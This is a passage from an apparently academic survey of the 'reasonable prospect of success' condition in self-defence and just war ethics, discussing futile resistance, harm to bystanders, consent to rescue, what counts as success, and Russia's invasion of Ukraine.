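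It is also hard to say how much harm defending honour can justify. Insults and humiliations threaten honour, but nobody may break a man's leg for an insult. Statman accepts that threats to honour are fairly minor, so he adds a special rule, which he admits is odd. When a victim cannot stop a physical attack, she may inflict as much harm to defend her honour as she would have been permitted to inflict to stop the attack. Frowe instead holds that the threat to the victim's standing grows with the physical threat and adds to it.

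Flanigan thinks Frowe's view would change the limits on ordinary self-defence too. He imagines an attacker who hates his victim and beats him badly enough to put him in a wheelchair for a long time. The attack on the victim's status is 40 per cent as bad as the physical attack. Neither is serious enough to justify killing the attacker, but the two together are, so Frowe would have to permit the killing. Flanigan thinks this departs seriously from what people normally believe about proportionality.

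Even if honour is valuable enough, Wayne may not need to shoot anyone to keep it. Øverland (2011), in *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain*, thinks a person's honour depends on his attitude to what he faces, not on whether he fires a few futile shots. If so, Wayne could keep his honour by facing the killers bravely, and the necessity requirement would require him to choose that less harmful option. A referee for Øverland's article disagreed, arguing that firing into the air would only expose Wayne's helplessness. Honour is a plausible reason to scratch an attacker, but it can justify killing one only if it is worth a great deal and nothing less harmful would protect it.

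### Futile resistance as protest

Flanigan argues that victims who resist in vain are protesting, by which he means expressing their rejection of the wrong done to them. His main example is Frederick Douglass, who fought back against Covey, a "slave breaker", after six months of brutal treatment. Douglass later wrote that he had told Covey he meant to resist, "come what might". He won the fight and Covey never harmed him again, but Flanigan thinks Douglass's decision would have been justified even if he had lost, because resistance was the fitting response to how Covey had treated him. He compares it to gratitude, which is the fitting response to kindness whether or not it achieves anything.

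On this account, a protest must be proportionate to the wrong, aimed at the person responsible for it, and adequate to express the victim's rejection of it. The last condition is meant to explain why she may do more than say "no". Flanigan thinks a grave wrong may call for a blow, just as a great kindness may call for a gift as well as thanks. The victim may always do less, since she is not obliged to give a fitting response.

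Gandhi and Martin Luther King led powerful protests without violence, which suggests that violent protest is unnecessary. Flanigan replies that non-violence often burdens the victim more than violence would, and that she need not bear this burden to spare her attacker. Where non-violence is no more burdensome, he describes it as a gracious response that goes beyond what the attacker deserves.

Flanigan criticises Statman and Frowe partly because people may not normally harm others to affirm their beliefs, but one can ask him why they may harm others to express rejection. He answers that the response is fitting, but he also holds that fittingness is a basic notion with no deeper explanation. Anyone who doubts that expressing something could justify a killing therefore has little reason to change their mind. The account also seems to suit non-lethal force better than killing, because Flanigan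 contrasts defence, which treats an attacker as something to be managed, with protest, which engages him as a person, and a dead attacker can't be engaged.

### What a guilty attacker deserves

William Bell argues in a 2026 article that culpable aggressors deserve to be resisted, according to the abstract in WashU's *Will Bell's "Defensive Desert" forthcoming in Philosophy and Public Affairs*. He does not treat this resistance as early punishment. The distinction helps with the worry about revenge, because a victim can resist an attacker only during the attack, whereas a court can punish him years later.

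Husak also appeals to the attacker's guilt. He doubts that honour is what matters, since a victim might scratch her killer out of sheer hatred and still do nothing wrong. He proposes that her resistance realises the principle that good should not yield to evil, which may make the world better even if it benefits nobody. But Husak complains that claims about intrinsic value often just restate the judgements they are supposed to support. His principle is open to the same complaint, because someone who thinks the scratch is wrong will deny that the principle permits it.

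People who think nobody ever deserves to suffer can reject Bell's proposal at the outset. Those who believe in desert may still ask why Wayne's shots count as resistance. The shots don't stop the killers or even slow them down, so they could look more like punishment that Wayne has no authority to impose.

### Steinhoff and Øverland on fighting in vain

Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, argues that people can resist an attack without reducing the harm it does. In his example, a man has thrown Sally to the ground and is pushing a knife towards her chest while she holds his wrist. He has decided to stab her exactly 20 seconds after her fall, so he pushes harder whenever she does, and she cannot delay him at all. Even if she knows this, Steinhoff thinks it would be very strange to deny that she is defending herself. If her grip also hurts the man, Steinhoff thinks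 her right to resist justifies hurting him without any further purpose. He concludes that justified self-defence has no success condition "worth its name".

This conclusion fits Steinhoff's explanation of the necessity requirement. He holds that a culpable attacker, who is himself using unnecessary violence, forfeits some of his rights against unnecessary force. An innocent attacker forfeits only his right against necessary force. Defenders must still avoid unnecessary force against a culpable attacker, as a precaution against harming innocent people by mistake.

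The example gives good reason to call Sally's struggle self-defence, but calling it that does not determine what she may do, which is why Husak regards the label as immaterial. Holding a murderer's wrist is also much easier to justify than killing him, and most people would allow it whatever they thought of Wayne's shots.

In another of Statman's cases, five men are about to rape a woman who has only two bullets. Shooting two of them would not frighten off the rest and might make them crueller. Steinhoff replies that she would still avert the threat from the two she shot. Frowe makes a similar point about someone who can kill only two of a group of murderers.

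McMahan challenges this reasoning with a case in which two murderers are independently trying to kill a victim who has one bullet. If she shoots the first, the second will kill her a moment later, so she gains only a moment of life. He compares the first murderer to a man who wrongly believes that his victim is a haemophiliac and will die if he pinches her. The pinch will cause her only a moment's pain. She may not kill him to prevent it, although he is trying to murder her. If a moment's pain is worse than losing a moment of life, McMahan argues, killing the first murderer must be disproportionate too. Steinhoff's reply is more convincing for rape, where each man's assault is a further harm, than for Wayne, whom the remaining attackers will kill anyway.

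Øverland likewise holds that people may sometimes fight culpable aggressors whom they have little or no hope of defeating. He thinks guilt reduces an aggressor's claim to protection, so a much smaller benefit to the victim can justify harming him. In a passage that Steinhoff quotes, he would let a victim kill some of a large group of aggressors "for whatever comfort it brings". On the sliding scale, Øverland gives a guilty attacker's death very little weight and counts the victim's comfort as a benefit. Flanigan objects that harming even someone who has no right against it needs a justification, and that a minor subjective benefit is not enough. The objection seems right for killing, but comfort might justify a minor injury such as a scratch.

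### McMahan's argument against pointless harm

McMahan holds that nobody can be liable to defensive harm that would achieve nothing or, in his terms, that effectiveness is internal to liability. In his test case, Shock, a murderer must hold down a lever for several minutes to divert a trolley onto a branch track where his victim is trapped. She can send one electric current along the track, which will give him a brief but intensely painful shock. Knowing this, he has strapped himself to the lever so that his weight will keep it down, which means the shock cannot save her.

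McMahan removes every other reason for shocking the murderer. He assumes that nobody deserves to suffer, that the murderer will never seriously harm anyone again, and that no one else will hear of the shock. He also assumes, with Gandhi, that a useless shock would demean the victim's dignity instead of affirming it. If people still feel that the victim may shock the murderer, McMahan suspects that they have not fully accepted these assumptions.

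His argument depends on a distinction between liability and desert. A person deserves harm because of what he has done, and this can be a reason to harm him even if nobody else is in danger. Liability applies only when somebody must suffer, and it determines who should bear the harm. Usually a wrongful attacker should bear it instead of his victim. In Shock, however, the victim will suffer just as much whether or not the murderer does, so the shock only adds to the total harm and there is none for him to bear in her place.

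McMahan also argues that without this condition, one could not judge whether the shock was proportionate. Proportionality compares defensive harm with the harm it prevents, and the shock prevents none. The shock would clearly be proportionate if compared with the murder itself. But comparing a harm with the wrong already committed is how one judges whether punishment is deserved, so liability would no longer differ from desert.

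A related case strengthens his position. A man runs at a victim with a meat cleaver, and she stops him by shooting him in one leg. She then shoots him in the other leg. McMahan thinks the second shot plainly wrongs him, even though he was trying to kill her seconds earlier. If his guilt had made him lose every right against being harmed, it would be hard to explain why that shot wrongs him.

Defenders of futile resistance can point out that the man with the cleaver has stopped attacking, whereas Husak's aggressor has not. Bell and Steinhoff could use this difference to condemn the second bullet while permitting the scratch. The difference is less helpful in another case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a poisoner has already given his victim a fatal dose with no antidote. The poisoner has finished acting, but the victim is still dying from the poison. Anyone who thinks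 the victim may kill the poisoner needs to explain how this differs from revenge, and anyone who thinks the victim may not needs to explain why Wayne may shoot.

McMahan's conclusion is compatible with letting Wayne fight. He accepts that the murderer in Shock might be liable to the shock if it really affirmed the victim's dignity, because it would then achieve something. He also allows that desert might justify harm to which a person is not liable. His argument therefore counts mainly against the view that guilt alone is enough, and Statman, Flanigan and Bell could still show that futile defence has some other point. They have a good case for minor harms. For killing, desert is probably the most promising reason, but it will persuade only those who already think attackers can deserve to die.

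### When a bystander is in the way

All these answers rely on the guilt of the person harmed, so they may not justify harming anyone else. Suppose that Wayne will die whether or not he shoots, and that he can shoot one of the killers only with a bullet that will also hit an uninvolved neighbour.

The neighbour has done nothing to deserve resistance and has forfeited no rights, so no justification like Bell's, Steinhoff's or Øverland's applies. On Steinhoff's view, Wayne even has a reason not to shoot, because Steinhoff bases the necessity requirement on precautions against harming the innocent.

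Protest takes more argument. Flanigan says a protest is fitting only if it is directed at someone responsible for the wrong, so Wayne could not protest by aiming at the neighbour. But Wayne is aiming at the killer and would hit the neighbour as a side effect, which this condition does not clearly forbid. He would need a lesser-evil justification for hitting the neighbour. Flanigan denies that protest is justified by the value it realises, so he cannot easily point to a good that would provide one.

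Honour could be such a good. For it to justify killing one attacker, whose death counts for 0.05, the threat to Wayne's honour must be more than a twentieth as bad as death. If harm to a bystander counts five times as much, defending Wayne's honour could also justify harming the neighbour in a way about a hundredth as bad as death, such as breaking a finger, but it would fall far short of justifying the neighbour's death. If a hundred or so people were in Wayne's position and the threats to their honour could be added together, defending their honour could justify killing the neighbour even if it saved none of them.

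Few people would accept that result. Supporters of the honour solution could avoid it by refusing to add up threats to honour when weighing them against a life. Even without that restriction, they would still be requiring the defence to succeed, because they would be claiming that it is likely to protect something valuable enough to outweigh the harm to the neighbour. That claim would have to pass the usual test for a lesser evil.

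Some philosophers, including Jonathan Quong, think people may give extra weight to their own interests even when they harm someone who is not liable. This doesn't help Wayne justify the shot as a defence of his life, because giving extra weight to his survival makes no difference when the shot has no chance of saving him.

The same answers also give little support to futile defence against a blameless attacker. A careful driver whose car is about to hit someone has shown the victim no contempt to protest against and does not deserve to be resisted. Husak concedes that he might have to change his view if the aggressor were acting under duress. Øverland applies the point to war, arguing that success matters more there than in private self-defence because the fighting normally kills civilians and soldiers who bear little or no guilt.

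## Why defence that endangers other people needs better odds

Few people would blame Wayne for shooting at the killers around his shelter, yet on the usual view a government with chances as poor as his should give up. Two differences might explain this. A government, unlike Wayne, decides for its soldiers and citizens, and a war, unlike his shooting, kills people who are not liable to be harmed. Arguments for the success condition often appeal to both differences at once, because they nearly always occur together in war. But they raise different moral problems, and only harming the non-liable always makes the odds matter.

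### Deciding for other people

Uniacke's appeal to political authority, in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, concerns the first difference. She thinks theorists overlook it when they apply almost the same principles to war and to personal self-defence, and treat the moral differences between them as matters of degree. One way to develop her argument is to compare a government to a trustee, who may bet her own money on a long shot but not her client's savings. Similarly, a woman who risks her life on a slim chance of beating an attacker does not have to justify the risk to anyone else. But a government that risks its citizens' lives needs reasons that those citizens could share, and it will have few if it expects to lose.

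Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, describes a case in which no bystanders are at risk. A man is in an elevator, and an aggressor is sawing through the cable. A passer-by could save the man by shooting the aggressor, but the man refuses her help because he is deeply committed to non-violence. Many people think she must then not shoot, even though the aggressor is liable to be killed.

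Now suppose the aggressor plans to imprison his victim for life. The passer-by's shot has one chance in ten of freeing the victim, and if it fails the aggressor will kill him. A victim who would rather die than live as a prisoner may take this gamble, and he may ask the passer-by to take it for him. If he is unconscious and she knows nothing about his wishes, she probably should not shoot. The odds are the same in both cases, so the shot is wrong in the second because the victim has not agreed to it. Someone who decides for another person needs that person's agreement, and the odds become important when she has to act without it.

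Governments usually have to act without the consent of the people they endanger. Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, points out that soldiers fight because their superiors command them to. Their role exposes them to danger, but their lives are as precious as anyone else's. If soldiers are extremely unlikely to protect either their fellow citizens or themselves, Lang thinks their leaders should not make them die for no discernible gain.

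This is a convincing argument against orders that can achieve nothing. It gives less support to a demanding standard, and Lang takes "reasonable" to mean only "not very low". Soldiers who have one chance in five of preventing a massacre are not dying for nothing. Whether their government may order them to fight depends on how many of them will die and how many people they might save. The argument is also weaker for volunteers, provided they have agreed to this particular fight and know the odds. Someone who joins an army in peacetime has not thereby agreed to fight a hopeless battle ten years later. But if every soldier had agreed to the fight, and it endangered no bystanders, their position would be much like Wayne's.

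### Harming people who are not liable

A defender who acts only for himself can still endanger others. Suppose Victor's grenade will kill his attacker and, if the bystander Billy is in range, break Billy's arm. Suppose also that a broken arm is a fiftieth as bad as death. With the weights used earlier, 0.05 for an attacker and 5 for a bystander, Victor needs more than a 0.05 chance of success if Billy is out of range, and more than 0.05 + 5 × 0.02, or 0.15, if Billy is in range. With a 0.1 chance, he may throw the grenade only if Billy is out of range. Victor's willingness to risk his own life doesn't change this, because he has no right to risk Billy's arm.

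Frowe's account of lesser-evil justifications has the same implication. In a passage Parry quotes, she writes that these justifications apply when one will "prevent substantially more harm than one causes". A defence that will probably fail prevents little harm on average, so even an individual may not use it if it puts bystanders at serious risk. On this account, the permission to fight against hopeless odds covers only harm to attackers. It looks like a general privilege of individuals because the standard examples leave out bystanders.

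Even certain success may not justify defence that kills a bystander. McMahan describes a woman who can either kill her two culpable attackers, which gives her a 99 per cent chance of surviving, or spare them and be certain to survive by doing something that kills a bystander. He thinks she must kill the attackers, because saving only her own life cannot justify the bystander's death.

A lone saboteur who blows up an occupying army's train beside a block of flats has no political authority, but he must still be able to tell the residents that his attack had a good enough chance of achieving something important. He owes them this because the attack endangers people who are not liable to be harmed. Uniacke's argument does not explain this requirement, since it concerns what governments owe to the people they govern. Harm to people who are not liable also explains most of what is wrong with hopeless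 wars. Political authority is still needed to explain why a government may not order conscripts into a doomed battle in uninhabited mountains, even though they would have been free to choose to fight it themselves.

Lang adds that poor odds may increase the harm to civilians. When the defending army cannot hold the enemy back, more civilians are likely to die, and an unscrupulous aggressor may target them deliberately. The fighting may also destroy infrastructure and cultural heritage that the community would need to recover. However, many of these civilians are the people the war is meant to protect, which may make endangering them easier to justify.

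### People who stand to gain

McMahan imagines a group of people, some of whom will be harmed unless a third party acts, though nobody knows which ones. Acting will cause less harm than it prevents, and the third party can choose whether the harm it causes falls on members of this group or on outsiders who were never in danger. Either way, the same number of people will be harmed, and equally severely. McMahan thinks the outsiders would suffer the greater wrong, because each member of the threatened group could regard the action as done for her sake, even if it ended up harming her.

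A defence can need much better odds when it endangers bystanders instead of the people it protects. Suppose a militia is about to attack a village of 1,000 people, each of whom has a 0.2 chance of dying in the attack. A rescue force can try to drive the militia off, but its shelling will give each villager a 0.03 chance of dying whether or not the rescue works. If deaths from the shelling count the same as deaths from the attack, the rescue needs more than a 0.15 chance of success, since 0.15 × 0.2 is 0.03. Now suppose the shells will instead fall on a neighbouring town that the militia does not threaten, killing 30 people there on average. If each of those deaths counts five times as much as a villager's, they count as much as 150 villagers' deaths. The attack would kill 200 villagers on average, so the rescue needs more than a 0.75 chance of success.

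Expected benefit therefore lowers the odds of success required, but it also depends on those odds. *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention* (Eggert 2018) quotes a passage in which McMahan says that civilians are expected beneficiaries only if the defence removes more risk than it adds. If the rescue had a 0.1 chance of success, it would remove a risk of 0.02 from each villager but add one of 0.03, so none of them would stand to gain. For the same reason, a government fighting a hopeless war cannot appeal to the benefit to its citizens.

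Eggert objects to giving beneficiaries less protection than outsiders, and is especially concerned about armies that use the idea to protect themselves. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO ruled out ground forces and kept its aircraft above the range of Serbian anti-aircraft weapons. It suffered no casualties, but its pilots could not aim as precisely, and an estimated 500 civilians died in an intervention meant to protect civilians. Eggert argues that beneficiaries stand to benefit only because someone is wrongly threatening them. They have done nothing to lose their rights, and she denies that being rescued from a wrong can weaken their claim not to be harmed.

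She accepts that benefit matters in some cases. If a man is hanging from a cliff, a rescuer should break his arm pulling him up rather than break the arm of someone standing nearby, because his survival more than makes up for the injury. She thinks this reasoning works only for harms that can be compensated, and death cannot be. In a second case, the rescuer can choose between a method with a 50 per cent chance of dropping the man to his death and one with a 50 per cent chance of dislodging a rock that will kill someone below. If the man falls, he gets no benefit to make up for his death.

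The rescuer still has a good reason to risk dropping him, because he will certainly fall if nobody helps, whereas the person below is safe until the rescuer acts. Similarly, each villager has a reason to want the rescue if it reduces her risk of death, and nobody in the neighbouring town has such a reason. Eggert is more persuasive about soldiers who pass their own risks on to the people they are rescuing. The villagers' interest in being rescued does not cancel their rights or show that they should bear a risk that the rescuers could bear instead. *Compensating beneficiaries* (2024) argues that people harmed in a military rescue may have a claim to compensation even if the rescue saved their lives.

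### Consent and refusal

A person who expects to benefit from a defence has not necessarily agreed to it. Parry (2025), in *Intervention and Consent*, argues that agreement and refusal both affect proportionality. If Billy accepts the risk from a grenade meant to free five kidnapped people, the risk to him counts for less, so the rescuer may act at lower odds of success. If some of the kidnapped people refuse to be rescued, the benefit to them counts for less, so she needs better odds.

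In his earlier article, Parry explains why refusal has this effect. He holds that people control whether others may use their good as a justification, much as they control the use of their property. In one of his examples, Bob is dying but refuses a medicine on religious grounds. His doctor may not save him by pumping it into his room as a gas, because the only justification would be Bob's own good, and Bob has ruled that out. In another example, Bob has only a slipped disc and again refuses to breathe the gas, but it would save the patient in the next bed from a lifelong debilitating illness. Parry thinks the doctor may well be permitted to release it in this case, although the benefit is smaller than saving Bob's life.

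He applies this to a case in which an aggressor is about to kill five people in an elevator. A rescuer can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Parry assumes for the sake of argument that saving five people can justify killing one, but that saving four cannot. Four of the five refuse to be saved because they are committed to non-violence. In Parry's view, the rescuer would then be killing a bystander to save one person, so she must not throw the grenade. If she could shoot the aggressor without endangering anyone else, saving the one person who wants to be saved would justify shooting him.

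Parry derives what he calls the Proportionate Consent Requirement from these cases. Under this requirement, defending a group is justified only if the benefits to those who do not validly refuse are enough to justify all the morally weighted harm. One can test whether a defence meets it by imagining that the people who refuse do not exist and asking whether causing the same harm to save the others would still be permissible.

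On the sliding scale, the required chance of success rises when some of the people to be saved refuse the defence. Suppose a defence will certainly kill one bystander and may save 50 people, and leave aside the harm to the attacker. With k at 5, its chance of success must exceed 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1. If 40 of the 50 refuse, it must exceed 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. If 46 refuse, no chance is high enough. Only the bystander's consent could lower the requirement below 0.1, because the consent of the people to be saved only allows the benefit to them to count in full.

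The obvious objection is that a few people could prevent everyone else from being saved. Suppose four of the five people in the elevator want to be saved and the fifth, whom Parry calls Rafi, refuses. Saving four is not enough to justify killing the bystander, so Rafi's refusal means that all five must die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that anyone who thinks a majority should not be able to block the defence of a minority will find it even worse for a minority to block the defence of a majority. One possible reply is that Rafi has a duty to consent, since he could save four people just by agreeing, and that his refusal is therefore invalid.

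Parry denies that Rafi has such a duty, because nobody has a reason to create a justification for killing an innocent person. In his example, a trolley is heading for four people. Diverting it would kill a bystander on a side track, and saving four lives is not enough to justify that. If a pedestrian called Barry stood on the main track, he would become a fifth potential victim, and diverting the trolley would become permissible. Parry finds it absurd to think Barry has any reason to do this, or to lay a sleeping stranger on the track instead. The claims of the four have already been weighed against the bystander's claim and found too weak. Using them again to argue that Barry should add a fifth life would count them twice.

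The comparison is not entirely convincing, because Barry would be putting a new person in danger, whereas Rafi is already in danger and will die if the rescuer does nothing. The four can reasonably say they are asking for his death to count as the loss it is. Lazar similarly argues that people cannot make their lives stop being valuable by refusing rescue. Parry answers that this argument would also allow doctors to force a blood transfusion on a patient who refuses one. But only the patient dies if he refuses a transfusion, so one can respect his refusal and still doubt that Rafi's should settle what happens to four other people.

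A few refusals can make a defence wrong only if it is barely proportionate. If the defence of the 50 people were certain to work, 44 of them could refuse without making it wrong. With a 0.11 chance of success, five refusals would make it wrong. Requiring consent therefore makes the most difference to defences with poor odds, which people also have most reason to refuse. Bowen argues in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other Defense, and Consent* that even if enough people have consented to make a war permissible, the refusal of others affects how the army may fight it.

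In practice a government can rarely find out who consents. Parry notes that oppressive regimes may prevent people from speaking, and that fear or false information can invalidate their answers. Lang suggests that popular support may help make a defence permissible, provided citizens have adequate information about the odds. Such support is good evidence that many people accept the risk to themselves, but it does not give them a right to accept it for neighbours who refuse it, for young children, or for civilians across the border.

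### Whether the condition favours the bully

If poor odds can make resistance wrong, an aggressor seems to gain moral protection by becoming stronger. Lang worries that this would mean criticizing underdogs for resisting, would encourage aggressors to build up their power, and would come close to the doctrine that "might is right". When a weaker man stands up to a bully who has cornered him, onlookers admire his courage and do not ask him to calculate his chances.

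Lang replies that war is not like a boxing match, because soldiers fight under orders and civilians die. The condition exists mainly to protect them. Similarly, a gunman who surrounds himself with hostages benefits because shooting at him becomes harder to justify, but the police who hold their fire are not taking his side. On the sliding scale, a guilty attacker gains some protection of his own when his victim's chance of success falls below 0.05, unless honour, protest or desert can justify harming him. At better odds, any further restriction comes from the harm to other people.

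Even with this reply, an aggressor who expects his victims to obey the condition still has a reason to build an overwhelming army. A fixed threshold makes this worse, because once he pushes their chances below the minimum, resistance is wrong however many people he means to kill. Under the sliding scale, victims need only half the chance of success against a stronger aggressor who threatens twice as many people. Resisting him is also easier to justify if Hurka is right that deterring other aggressors counts as a benefit. Poor odds also give other states a reason to help, since their help could raise the victims' chances enough to make fighting permissible.

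The success condition most benefits a very strong aggressor who promises not to hurt anyone who submits. Philosophers call this the problem of bloodless invasion. If the victims surrender, they lose their independence but not their lives, so a defence would avert less harm and therefore needs better odds. Lang doubts that the victims should believe this promise. An aggressor who is prepared to kill them for resisting has shown no regard for their interests, and may enslave or kill them once they have disarmed.

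Lang also argues that victims may resist even if they do believe it. Suppose a mugger threatens to kill a man unless he hands over £50. The man may not kill to keep £50, but he may push the mugger away. If he does, the mugger will try to kill him, and the man may then kill the mugger in self-defence. Lang thinks that because the man knows this will happen, he may use lethal force at once. In the same way, a country may use lethal force against an invader who will kill its people if they resist.

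This argument depends on what the mugger has made himself liable to, so it does not justify harming anyone else. The man may not fire through a crowd when he could save everyone by giving up £50. A state's independence is worth far more than £50, and protecting it might justify some harm to bystanders if the chance of success were good enough. But Lang also thinks that a victim state should not take decisions that will predictably lead to mass slaughter, unless it suspects that its people face enslavement or mass killing anyway.

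## What counts as success and how well its chances can be judged

Whether a country's odds are poor depends on what it is trying to do. In August 1914 Belgium had almost no chance of keeping the German army out and a better chance of slowing it down, and it could almost certainly show the world that it would resist. The success condition forbids Belgium to fight if success means stopping the invasion, but hardly restricts it if success means showing resistance. Applying the condition therefore requires judging which aims count and how likely the country is to achieve them.

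In her 2011 article, Harbour asks for a higher standard of evidence when judging the chances of success. By Buzar's account, she wants leaders to estimate their chances from facts, not from how strongly they feel about their cause. Her definition of success also includes morally defensible aims that a country can achieve without a military victory. She argues that leaders must accept moral responsibility for the losses if the war fails, which she thinks no other just war condition requires. She also wants them to apply the success condition again during the fighting, when they decide whether to continue.

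Her demand for evidence makes the condition harder to meet, while the wider range of aims makes it easier. Evidence is scarcest for those wider aims. A general staff can compare two armies, but it has much less evidence for judging whether a lost war will discourage some other aggressor ten years later.

### Aims short of victory

In *What Should We Hope For?*, Syse (2024) offers three definitions of success. The most demanding is full victory without unreasonable losses. A country can also succeed by achieving limited military aims that may make victory possible later, such as slowing an invasion or destroying infrastructure the invader needs. It may even succeed psychologically, by convincing its own people and its allies that it is willing and able to fight.

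Whether a defence meets the success condition depends on what its leaders could reasonably expect beforehand. Norway in 1940 had little hope of driving out the Germans, but by fighting it made the occupation harder for them and gave important people and resources time to escape. Its government could foresee the value of an evacuation. Allied troops helped to recapture the port of Narvik in late May, after their governments had decided to withdraw them, and the Germans were back within days. Syse still regards the campaign as a great tactical and psychological success that probably led the German command to give up the idea of a naval landing in Britain. He also credits Greek resistance in 1940 and 1941 with delaying the German attack on the Soviet Union, but the Greek government could not have justified fighting Italy by that delay, because nobody in Athens knew the attack was coming.

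McInerney counts deterrence as success, because preventing later invasions is a way of defending others. A losing defence can deter by destroying enough of the aggressor's army, or by showing aggressors in general that their victims fight back. His evidence includes the invasion of the Falklands. Argentina's president later said he had thought a British military response "scarcely possible". McInerney also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who interprets Finland's resistance in 1939 as an attempt to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. On this definition, Belgium could have met the condition in 1914. Deterrence is the most convincing of the wider aims, since it protects people from the same kind of wrong that gave the country its just cause. But how much a losing defence deters is very uncertain. Germany invaded Belgium again in 1940, and nobody knows how many invasions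 Belgium's example prevented.

Psychological success raises a different problem, because a country largely achieves it just by fighting. An essay in Public Discourse suggests that Poland's doomed defence in 1939 kept its national identity alive and earned it a place in a future settlement. If aims like these are enough, almost any militarily hopeless war has a good chance of success, and the condition rules out almost nothing. Syse also notes that leaders sometimes adjust their definition of success during a war so that they can claim success after an apparent failure.

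The sliding scale largely solves this problem, because it takes account of how much each aim is worth. Suppose resistance has a 0.05 chance of repelling an invasion that would otherwise kill 100,000 people, and will cause 8,000 units of morally weighted harm whether or not it works. It averts 5,000 deaths on average, so it is disproportionate. The government then changes its stated aim to delaying the invader. It has a 0.9 chance of doing this, and a successful delay would let 1,000 people in the next country escape death. Its chance of "success" has risen from 0.05 to 0.9, but the delay saves only another 900 people on average, and the total of 5,900 is still less than 8,000. If a successful delay would save 4,000 people, the total would be 8,600 and the defence would be proportionate. Under a fixed threshold, the government could pass simply by choosing an easier aim.

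Leaders could still exaggerate the value of honour or morale, though Hurka's restriction on which goods count would limit this. Bryan McGraw, whose view Joustra summarises, would replace "likelihood of success" with "likely consequences", so that leaders also had to consider what kind of peace would follow and what would happen if they did not fight. This is close to Hurka's proportionality condition.

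### Ukraine

Recent writers on the condition discuss the Russian invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 more than any other case. Three weeks earlier General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, told members of Congress behind closed doors that a full-scale invasion could take Kyiv in three days and kill 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers, according to Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*. The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* quotes similar forecasts. Scholars at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in November 2021 that Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours". In January 2022 *The Economist* suggested that Russia might reach the city as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003.

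President Zelensky turned down an American offer to evacuate him, and the Russian advance on Kyiv failed. By April Milley was telling Congress that the war could last years, Fox News reported. *‘Well over’ 100,000 Russian troops killed or injured in Ukraine* (Copp, 2022) reports that in November he put Russian losses at more than 100,000. That figure includes the wounded, so it can't be compared directly with his forecast of 4,000 deaths, but the forecast was plainly far too low. Ukraine also suffered heavy losses. After a year, 18,000 Ukrainian civilians had been killed or injured and up to 13,000 soldiers were dead, according to estimates cited in *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?* (Neilsen, 2023).

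Buzar wrote in 2024 that the war in Ukraine had looked like a stalemate for at least a year. The United States tried to broker a peace between March and May 2025 and failed. According to *How do wars end*, published by the French military research institute IRSEM, Russia wanted to go straight to a settlement on its own terms, while Ukraine wanted a ceasefire before any negotiations.

Whether Ukraine's defence has succeeded depends on the aim. It prevented the quick conquest Milley had described and kept an independent government in Kyiv, but it has not recovered all the territory Russia took. Early in the war Zelensky said he would regard a return to the lines of 24 February as a victory, but by December 2022 he was insisting on recovering the whole country. Neilsen cites a Gallup poll in which 91 per cent of Ukrainians defined winning as recovering all of it, including Crimea, and adds that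 experts thought this highly unlikely.

Buzar applies his exemption for survival to these changing aims. In February 2022 the state's existence was at stake, so he thinks Ukraine was permitted to fight whatever its odds. By 2024 he considered its survival provisionally secure. He therefore thought the government had to ask whether it had a reasonable chance of regaining its 2014 borders and, if not, whether it should negotiate. This reasoning works only if survival can be separated from territory. A settlement that let Russia rearm and attack again would put survival back at risk, which is presumably why he imagines a peace with strong security guarantees. He admits that a government may be better placed than a philosopher to judge whether it could get such a peace.

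Experts disagree about how wrong the forecasts were. Cohen and O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), accuse the expert community of grossly overestimating Russia and dismissing Ukraine's chances, both with unjustified certainty. Renz, in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), argues that specialists were far from agreeing that Russia would win quickly. The two accounts differ partly about who counts as an expert, since Renz includes only analysts who know Russian and had a record of research on the Russian military. Before the invasion, the specialists she cites warned of poor logistics, low morale and popular resistance, and none confidently predicted a Russian victory within weeks. She blames politicians and pundits for the exaggerated picture of Russian strength, which also helped the case for higher defence spending. If Renz is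 right, a Ukrainian leader who consulted the best-informed people in early 2022 would have had reasonable grounds for hope.

The forecasts also affected Ukraine's chances. Cohen and O'Brien argue that governments restricted military aid before the invasion and delayed advanced weapons after it began because they expected Ukraine to collapse before it could use them. A country that looks likely to lose may therefore get less help and become more likely to lose. Its leaders have to estimate their chances assuming they will stay and fight, since the decision to stay may itself bring in allies.

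But if the pessimists' evidence was the best available and gave Ukraine one chance in ten, a threshold of even odds would have required surrender. The sliding scale would probably still have allowed Ukraine to fight, because so much was at stake. Neilsen reports that Russian forces unlawfully killed at least 441 civilians near Kyiv and forcibly took children from their families. People who feared such treatment under occupation had reason to fight at quite low odds.

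### Revising the condition or dropping it

Neilsen draws two possible lessons from the war in Ukraine. One is to widen the definition of success to include weakening the aggressor, strengthening alliances, keeping most of the country's independence, or fighting to a stalemate. She points out that the armistice in Korea has held for 70 years. Keeping most of one's independence is clearly a partial success, but some of her other examples need more argument. She mentions the fall of the rouble, for instance, but impoverishing ordinary Russians helps to justify Ukraine's defence only if it makes further aggression less likely.

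More radically, she proposes removing the condition from jus ad bellum. She argues that revisionists use it to forbid defences like Ukraine's, which she finds troubling, and that traditionalists set it aside as soon as a state's survival is threatened, so it does not affect their verdict. But it can still affect the verdict when survival is not threatened. Braun (2024), in *Just War and Likelihood of Success*, distinguishes wars of necessity from wars of choice and, according to Joustra's summary, treats the condition as secondary and more relevant to wars of choice, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This revives Suárez's distinction between defensive and offensive wars.

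Neilsen also appeals to the population's will to fight. She denies that Ukrainian civilians are mere bystanders, because the army is fighting on their behalf and stands to protect them, and many of them have volunteered. She suggests that if the people want to resist at poor odds, they have the right to decide to do so. Their willingness gives the government consent from many of those it endangers. It also improves the odds, and forecasters who neglected Ukrainian morale underestimated Ukraine's chances. But people can consent only to the risk to themselves. Neilsen's argument therefore supports requiring a lower chance of success for a defence with popular support, but not disregarding its chances altogether.

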